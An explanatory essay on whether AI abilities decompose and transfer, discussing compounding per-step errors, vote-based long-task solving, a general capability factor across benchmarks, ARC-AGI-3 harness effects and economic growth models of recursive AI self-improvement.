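H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
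|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this calculation, often cited as a reason language models can't do long tasks, also means that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes those tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test with short questions. Progress on long tasks could therefore be fast even while improvement on short tests slows.

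One experiment measured how far models can get when they are given the plan. Each model received a list that assigned numbers to many common words. It was then given one word at a time and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

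The errors were not independent. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models were more likely to get the next step wrong, even though each step only required adding a number to the running total. Larger models were just as susceptible. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, perhaps because they don't look back at their earlier answers.

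Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model can do in one go with 80% accuracy. The last column converts each result into an average error rate per step, assuming the steps are independent.

| Model (2025) | Steps | One error in about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 steps |

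GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, although their reliability per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures no longer show what the best models can do. The task also involved no planning and only one kind of step. Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in practice.

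A model that detects its mistakes can do better than the formula predicts, but checking can also introduce errors. Sun and colleagues found that in about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had reached the right answer during its reasoning and then abandoned it.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Schmidhuber's solver learned a short general procedure. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. To finish half the time, a model could average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. According to the paper, the best language models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

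Their system, MAKER, never asks a model for the whole solution. It works through the puzzle one move at a time.

1. It gives a fresh copy of the model only the information needed for the next move.
2. It discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as the wrong format.
3. It collects further answers until one has k more votes than any other.
4. It makes that move and passes the new position on.

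If the right move gets each vote with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose a model is right 99% of the time. The table shows how much voting helps over the full 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (k) | One wrong move in about | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 100 | practically zero |
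| 2 | 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 96 million | 99% |

With a required lead of four votes, each move takes about 4.1 votes on average, so the system needs around 4.3 million answers in total. Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer, while the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the lead. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that had no special training in reasoning.

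Voting works here because it happens after every move. If the same model wrote out the whole solution each time, each attempt would have about a 1 in 10^4,577 chance of being perfect, so there would be no correct answer to vote for. This may also be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting added little when each answer covered many steps.

#### Why the puzzle splits so cleanly

The Towers of Hanoi has several features that make this possible. The current position shows everything that matters about the earlier moves, so a fresh copy of the model doesn't need to know how the disks got there. The next move also follows from a simple rule. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of another disk. No position allows more than three legal moves, so it is easy to see whether two answers agree. Finally,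 a correct move never turns out later to have been a mistake.

In Simon's terms, voting turns each move into a stable block. Voting is harder to apply to software development, because a choice that looks fine today can force a team to redo its work months later, and two good programmers rarely write identical code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could be used to check whether two different answers mean the same thing, but that check can also be wrong.

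#### When the errors are shared

Voting also requires the right answer to be more popular than any wrong one at every step. Suppose that at one position in the puzzle, the model chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. If a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the right move wins only about 16% of the time. The chance of a perfect solution is then at most about 16%, however reliable the model is elsewhere, and requiring a larger lead would lower it further.

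The model's average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because one bad position in a million hardly changes the average. Using more copies of the same model doesn't help, because they share the same weakness. A different model might help if it had learned from different data, and an outside check, such as running a program, would be better still. Discarding confused answers removes some shared errors, but not those where the wrong answer looks normal.

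### Finding the split

Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already divided the task into steps, and they treat how to find a good division as a separate open question. For most hard problems, finding a good division is a large part of the work.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to do some of the decomposition themselves. A harness is the software around a model that controls what text it sees and what tools it can use. In theirs, the model writes a program that cuts a long text into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the results. After reinforcement learning on short tasks only, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. For example, a system that has learned to label the questions in a short file can use the same program on a much longer one. The same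 model without a harness improved less on the longer tasks.

Some of these divisions also helped with new material. A system trained to find texts in a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many candidates. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs of tasks because they divide up in the same way, so the result shows that a model can reuse a division, but it doesn't show how often different fields share one. With a different harness, Pi, the model learned habits such as writing out long lists by hand, which worked on short texts and failed on long ones.

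With a good harness, practising skills separately can also improve performance on the whole task, contrary to the finding that it does little. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights on easy artificial versions of the individual calls it would have to make. This raised its scores on eight difficult benchmarks by an average of 26.9%, even though it had not practised the full tasks. The harness already handled much of the combining, so it was enough to improve the individual calls.

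### Training on combined answers

If a model can solve the parts of a problem it can't yet solve whole, it could combine its answers to the parts and train on the result. It would then learn to solve the whole problem directly, and that problem could become a part of a still larger one. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on very small models, with 14 million weights. The researchers chose how to divide the problems into parts. The models learned to solve problems well beyond those they started with, going, for example, from adding numbers of up to 7 digits to adding numbers of up to 23. When they trained instead on their own direct answers to the longer sums, they improved little or not at all.

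The loop depended heavily on how well the model could do the individual parts at the start. In one task, the model had to find a route through a series of connected rooms. A model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time averaged 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. Compounding error explains much of this. If a model joins thirteen single-room routes, the result is right about 93% of the time for the stronger model and 5% for the weaker one, so the weaker model mostly trains on mistakes.

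A model can solve each part of a problem correctly and still combine the parts into a wrong answer. Shin and colleagues had the model add long numbers by splitting them into blocks and joining the sums. To add 1160 and 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. Joining these gives 33105, but the answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the left block. These errors eventually stopped the model from improving. Leaving out all sums with such a carry let it improve again, and it still learned to solve those sums, probably because it had seen carries inside the blocks.

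This remedy failed on a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Each training example joined two shorter strings and used the longer of their runs as the answer. That answer is wrong when a longer run crosses the join. For example, joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, although neither half has a run longer than four. Shin and colleagues could filter out the wrong answers, but none of the remaining examples had a run longer than the longest run in either half. When the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half, the model almost never answered correctly, with or without the filter.

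## Whether abilities rise together in people and in released models

Most of the experiments on transfer used small models or artificial tasks. People and released AI systems take a much wider range of tests, and in both groups, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This pattern is weaker support for the decomposability argument than it seems, because it appears in people even though training one ability seldom improves distant ones.

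### General intelligence and failed training

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that a single underlying ability, general intelligence (g), was responsible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one number per person typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Sets of tests that psychologists designed independently rank people almost identically on g, with correlations above 0.95.

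If one ability lies behind all the tests, practice on one of them might help with the rest. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) looked for this effect in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably faster, and took other marking tests before and after. The first paper in the series, which tested six people, concluded that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones and may even harm them. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice spreads only where two functions have identical elements. Premise 2 of the decomposability argument also makes transfer depend on shared parts, but the experiments suggested that even similar tasks share few of them.

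Most modern trials have had similar results. Participants practise memory tasks, video games, music or chess in the hope of becoming better thinkers in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses. Training working memory improved performance on similar memory tests, but far transfer, for example to reasoning or language, was close to zero when the control group also did some plausible activity. Without such an activity, the trained group may do better simply because its members expect to. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found the same for one commercial memory programme, with near-zero far transfer across 50 studies.

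Individual studies that report large benefits are weak evidence against this. With 20 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, any study of that size that reports a significant benefit overstates the effect at least sixfold.

### How abilities can correlate without transfer

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation of Spearman's correlations that needs no single ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements, each person has a random half of them, and each test draws on 50. Two tests then have 25 elements in common on average, and their scores correlate at about

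25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The correlation comes entirely from shared parts. But if practice on one test gave people some of its 50 elements at random, their scores on a second test would rise half as much as on the first, and the gains in the trials were far smaller than that. Practice may mostly improve things that only the practised test needs, such as tricks for remembering lists of digits, or the shared elements may be hard to train. So premise 2 could be true of human abilities even if practising one ability does little for those unlike it.

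Correlation between abilities therefore doesn't show that improving one improves another. Transfer would produce a correlation, but so would anything else that raises both abilities, such as good schooling. The trials are weak evidence of how much transfer occurs in AI systems, because a few weeks of practice change an adult brain much less than training changes a model. But the distinction between correlation and transfer matters just as much for AI, where most of the evidence on released systems is correlational.

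### One score for forty-one benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and looks for the values that best fit the known scores. In the index, these values are related by an S-shaped curve:

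expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can also use the formula to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer one scores 90% on that benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The newest model scores 90% on the hard one. If scores rise with capability at the same rate on both benchmarks, the newest model should score about 99% on the easy one. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

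The index gives each model a single capability score, so it assumes a general factor and can't show by itself that one exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests whether one exists using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation.

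Other analyses found an even stronger general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Krakauer used published scores of models released up to 2025. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed two further collections. The last column gives the number of factors larger than those in random data of the same size.

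| Analysis | Data | Share of variation in the first factor | Factors beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | about 50% | 1, with a borderline second |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
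| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |

These shares mostly restate how closely the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first factor's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The average correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79, which would give 81% for twelve benchmarks, close to the actual 79%. Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8%. Epoch's figure may be lower partly because it had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

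The second factor in Epoch's data separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this factor were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made its models this way on purpose by concentrating on agentic coding.

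Zhu also tested whether knowing more than one factor helps to predict a model's scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use. A model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in these scores. Three factors explained 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A buyer could therefore estimate these scores fairly well from a model's other scores, but this doesn't mean a developer could raise them by training on something else.

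### Why models might improve at everything at once

A strong general factor can arise simply because newer models are better. Suppose older models average 30% on both a law test and a coding test, and newer models average 80% on both. Suppose also that within each generation the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across both generations, the scores correlate at 0.96. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to correlate highly with each other.

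Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each model's performance with that expected for its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. In Zhu's data, the correction lowered a slightly different measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on that drop includes zero.

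A general factor that remains after this correction still isn't evidence of transfer. Companies that release models in the same month have different amounts of money and computing power, and a richer company can afford more of everything that raises scores.

- **Larger models.** A larger model trained with more computing power usually does better at most subjects.
- **More data on every subject.** A developer can buy or create training material for law, medicine and coding separately, so that all three improve together.
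- **Training for known tests.** Developers know which benchmarks customers look at. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate models that developers optimised for them, and sees some evidence that this is more common among models with openly available weights.

If training larger models with more computing power raises every ability, a discovery that halves the computing power needed to train a model would allow broad gains without separate work on each subject. An intelligence explosion could then happen even if learning law never helped with coding. If the gains instead come from separate data and training for each subject, a self-improving system would have to do that work subject by subject.

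Epoch AI calls these possibilities a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs every task, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to do unrelated work for each ability. A company that improved its model by 5 points in each of ten subjects would have done one piece of work in the deep world and ten in the contingent world, but its benchmark scores would be the same in both.

The second factor is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Claude models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics when Anthropic concentrated on coding. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries. But developers might spend that money even if training transferred well, since direct training can be the quickest way to satisfy a customer.

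### Whether newer models are more specialised

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On the same five benchmarks, its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Among four later models, tested on four benchmarks, it was 64%. These later models include reasoning models, which seem to differ from the others along a second dimension, but four models are too few to confirm this.

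A fall like this can also happen without any specialisation. When most models approach the top score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, but random measurement errors don't. If real differences have a variance of 100 and errors a variance of 10, two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.91. If the real variance falls to 20, the correlation falls to 0.67, although the tests still measure the same ability. The general factor is still strong in Zhu's more recent data, which include newer benchmarks.

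Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, a gain in one ability tends to come at the expense of another, with an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders of the five scores. This isn't evidence of a trade-off, because removing the general factor itself makes the correlation negative. Subtracting a model's general score from its five results leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the tests contribute equally, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

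Within that average, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with short programming problems. This fits the idea that subjects within a group share parts, but the groups don't match the usual division into mathematics, science and programming.

### Different speeds and different starting points

A general factor describes how models rank, but not how much they can do in each field. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of METR's own tasks involve software, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks in several fields.

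In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

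The similar growth rates could come from a common cause, such as larger models, or from steady separate work in each field. The gap in computer use is easier to interpret. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A model could have been good at planning a task and still failed because it couldn't click the right button. This bottleneck counts against premise 4, but it may disappear quickly once developers work on it, since more accurate clicking helps with almost every task on a screen.

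The driving result is weaker evidence about transfer, because Tesla's system is separate from the language models that improved so quickly at mathematics, and there is no reason to expect training one system to improve another.

METR regards each estimate as noisy. Many benchmarks had no measured human times, and some horizons lay outside the range of task lengths the benchmark covered. The fields also leave out most well-paid work, such as management and nursing. Computer use has improved since 2025, but METR hasn't published a comparable set of horizons for current models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in 2026 that it still expected horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

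### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Epoch AI suggested that a benchmark could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one if it measured something unusual that developers had not trained for. In March 2026, ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, an attempt to measure how well an AI system learns something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them.

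In March, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. That score comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

The harness makes so much difference because the games require a player to remember what it has learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long game. The alternative keeps the reasoning and summarises older material.

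| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, unpublished games | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fairer comparison, 7.8% with 62.7%, still shows a very large gain.

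Part of that gain may come from better note-taking, because the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as unusually precise, with a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but 17.5% on the low reasoning setting, perhaps because a model with no private reasoning works through more of the problem in the notes it can keep. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% on all six reasoning settings.

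#### A general gain or targeted work

The result could reflect a gain in general ability. The scored games are unpublished, so Astra could not have memorised their solutions. With OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is close to the test implied by Chollet's 2017 argument, which is whether a system becomes good at something unfamiliar with less practice than a beginner needs. OpenAI also reports top scores for Astra in cybersecurity, science and professional work, which one would expect if a broad ability had improved.

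It may also reflect targeted work. Developers had six months to study 25 public games, and they could have made thousands of similar ones for training. The unpublished games would then test only near transfer. Top scores in other fields don't rule this out, because OpenAI may have trained for those fields separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but that doesn't tell us whether the training included games like these. ARC Prize doesn't say what Astra trained on either, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

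The results for Sol suggest that the benchmark understated what earlier models could do. Sol scored only 7.8% on it, but also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't have to teach its models from scratch to handle new games. But Sol's training data probably included a lot about the first Slay the Spire, so the sequel wasn't entirely new to it.

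It would help most to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. If it used none, targeted work could hardly explain the rise. If it used many, training a second version of Astra without them would show how much they contributed. A score near 60% for that version would support the view that the rise came from general improvement, while a score near Sol's would support the view that it came from targeted work.

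Outsiders could instead use the same harness to test Sol and Astra on new games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in format as well as rules, for example with text or sound in place of a grid. Most of Astra's lead should disappear if it came from practising on similar games. If the lead survived, Astra would have learned something more general than how to play this kind of game, though that might still be because OpenAI trained it on a very wide range of tasks.

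## From better models to faster AI research

A gain like Astra's speeds up recursive self-improvement only as far as it speeds up AI research. Chalmers had to assume a link between improving AI and other abilities. Economists have since expressed a link of this kind as a quantity that one could in principle measure.

### How much of a gain has to reach research

Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both draw on a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems and R for research input, meaning the combined work of people, AI systems and experiments. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

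R^λ × A^(−β)

The number λ (lambda) describes how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research input stays the same, each doubling of ability cuts the growth rate by 29%. A high β could arise if many parts have to change together, as in McNerney's model.

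Now let s be the share of a general gain that reaches research, in logarithmic terms. Doubling ability multiplies research input by 2^s, which is 2 if s is 1 and about 1.6 if s is 0.7. Research input therefore rises as A^s, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(sλ − β)

Growth accelerates only if sλ is greater than β. The table shows the effect of s when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so λ/β is 1.2. Ability starts growing at a rate that would double it every year. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

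| s | Change in growth rate with each doubling of ability | Years until ability is 1,000 times higher | Years until it is a million times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7% | 7 | 11 |
| 0.83 | none | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | −5% | 13 | 36 |
| 0.3 | −20% | 37 | 370 |

In the first row, ability goes to infinity after about 14 years, so the equation must stop applying before then. In the third row, growth keeps slowing forever, even though seven-tenths of every gain still reaches research. So even strong transfer can be too weak for an intelligence explosion. Benchmarks may also be too noisy to tell the two cases apart early on, since after three years ability has risen about tenfold in the first row and sevenfold in the third.

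In some recent models, A stands for efficiency instead of ability, so the question of transfer doesn't arise. These models assume AI that can already do research as well as a person. Doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so s is 1 by definition. Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, not in intelligence. He thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But such models provide no evidence that gains in ability carry over to research, because they start with AI that is already good at it.

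### Where the feedback stands now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI development meets the condition for acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and in effect split s into two parts. The first is how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The second is how much each point raises research productivity.

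They take λ/β to be about 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year, and if progress has kept a steady pace, the extra research has just offset the rising difficulty. Growth then accelerates if tripling efficiency more than triples research productivity. Spread over the 7 points, that threshold is a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, which corresponds to an s of about 0.56. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.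 Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from engineers' own estimates.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates they cite differ. The table shows the recalculated threshold for four of these estimates, assuming that research input still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
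|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for determining whether AI progress is sustaining its own acceleration.

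It also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, whatever the size of the model. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests instead that many algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would not help at all until developers had enough computing power to use it. AI researchers could then keep discovering better algorithms while the ability of the models they could actually train levelled off.

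### Slow steps and substitutes

The share of a gain that reaches research also depends on the steps in research that AI doesn't speed up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general rule for a computer with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Making 90% of the work 100 times faster therefore makes the whole about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the whole would be only 10 times faster. This quantifies Maxwell's worry about tasks with many unlike subtasks. Making 99% of the work 100 times faster would make the whole about 50 times faster, which shows why the last slow steps matter so much.

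Amdahl's rule applies when every result needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work. But researchers may be able to do more of the work that has become faster and less of the rest. The table uses the same 90% and factor of 100, and varies only how far one kind of work can substitute for the other.

| How the two kinds of work combine | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| Every result needs fixed amounts of both | 9 times |
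| More of one partly makes up for less of the other | 63 times |
| One can fully replace the other | 90 times |

(The three figures are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic averages of 100 and 1, with weights of 90% and 10%.)

For example, a team might spend nine days writing and running experiments for every day it spends choosing which ones to run. If experiments come to take almost no time or computing power, the team can run all of them and hardly needs to judge which are promising. But if each experiment uses ten thousand chips for a month, the team can't run them all, however quickly it can write the code, and choosing well becomes more valuable than before.

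Experiments at leading companies do use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. Whether better researchers could make do with fewer or smaller experiments is unknown. One attempt to estimate from past data how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other was inconclusive. As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone brought little extra progress but doubling both brought a lot, the two would be poor substitutes.

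Uneven help from AI can also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that step uses raises overall efficiency by 33%. A second halving adds 20%, and a third adds 11%. Even if the step used no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

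Research on self-improving systems supports the same conclusion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals used to judge whether a system has improved, from formal proof checkers down to the system's own assessment of its work. The demonstrated gains were larger where the signal was more reliable. But nearly all the papers studied systems that improve against a fixed standard. Someone still has to decide which standard is worth using, and a better checker doesn't help with that decision.

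### Decisions that an AI system can't guess

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) tries to work out how much human effort remains as AI agents improve. He treats a task as a long series of decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants for the routine ones, but the person has to spell out the novel ones. The person also has to divide up the task, check the results and correct mistakes.

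In one of Liang's simulations, three decisions in ten are novel. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, and never catches its own mistakes. If spelling out one decision takes one unit of effort, the person spends an average of 0.84 units per decision. A much better agent gets 99% and 70% right and catches 80% of its mistakes, which cuts the person's effort to 0.36 units. But spelling out the novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of that, and making the agent more accurate doesn't reduce it.

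In both cases, a task twice as long takes the person twice as much effort. Liang concludes that better agents reduce human effort, but that it still grows in proportion to the task unless the agent can handle everything. He bases this on five assumptions and explains how each could fail.

1. **Each decision is separate.** In practice, one high-level instruction might settle many decisions at once.
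2. **A constant share of decisions is novel.** Many decisions fall between routine and novel, although Liang thinks this would not change the result.
3. **People have to inspect the output.** Tests or formal proofs can sometimes do the checking.
4. **People know what they want and set the goals.** An agent that pursues its own goals is outside the model.
5. **The agent doesn't learn during the task.** Liang considers this the assumption most likely to fail.

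The fifth assumption makes a large difference. If the chance that a decision is novel falls from 1 at the first decision to 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, a task with 1,000 decisions contains seven or eight novel ones on average, compared with 300 if three in ten are novel.

The second assumption matters more for the decomposability argument. Liang holds the share of novel decisions fixed, but transfer should lower it, because a model would recognise familiar parts in unfamiliar problems. With the better agent in his simulation, reducing that share from 30% to 3% would cut the person's effort from 0.36 units per decision to about 0.06. Effort would still grow in proportion to the task, but one person could direct about six times as much work. Liang's model therefore gives a reason to expect people to remain a bottleneck as long as novel decisions are common, but it doesn't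 show how common they will be in AI research.

Liang doesn't claim to refute predictions of rapid progress. He expects AI to greatly speed up the use of existing knowledge, while new insights still have to come one after another. That may be a fair description of research with current agents, but the dispute is about whether AI systems can supply the insights too.

### How long each round takes

Even a strong feedback loop takes time to work. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one improvement in AI and the next improvement that results from it. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, take seconds. A loop that depends on better methods for initial training takes months, and one that depends on a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects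 their gains to run out quickly.

He illustrates the importance of generation time with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. After four years, speed would be infinite.

Now suppose that each doubling takes at least six months, perhaps because a chip factory takes some minimum time to build however fast its designers think. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From the third doubling on, growth is exponential, with speed quadrupling every year. This is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

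Ord proves a general version of this result, assuming that ability rises in separate steps. For ability to go to infinity in a finite time, generation times have to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Larger gains per round can't make up for a minimum generation time. He thinks such a minimum is very likely, and describes a plausible course of events with four phases:

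1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
4. Ability approaches a limit, and growth slows.

The third phase requires each round to improve ability by a constant percentage. If improvements got harder to find and transfer didn't make up for it, growth would slow sooner. A minimum generation time also doesn't make the process safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade's progress every year, even without further acceleration.

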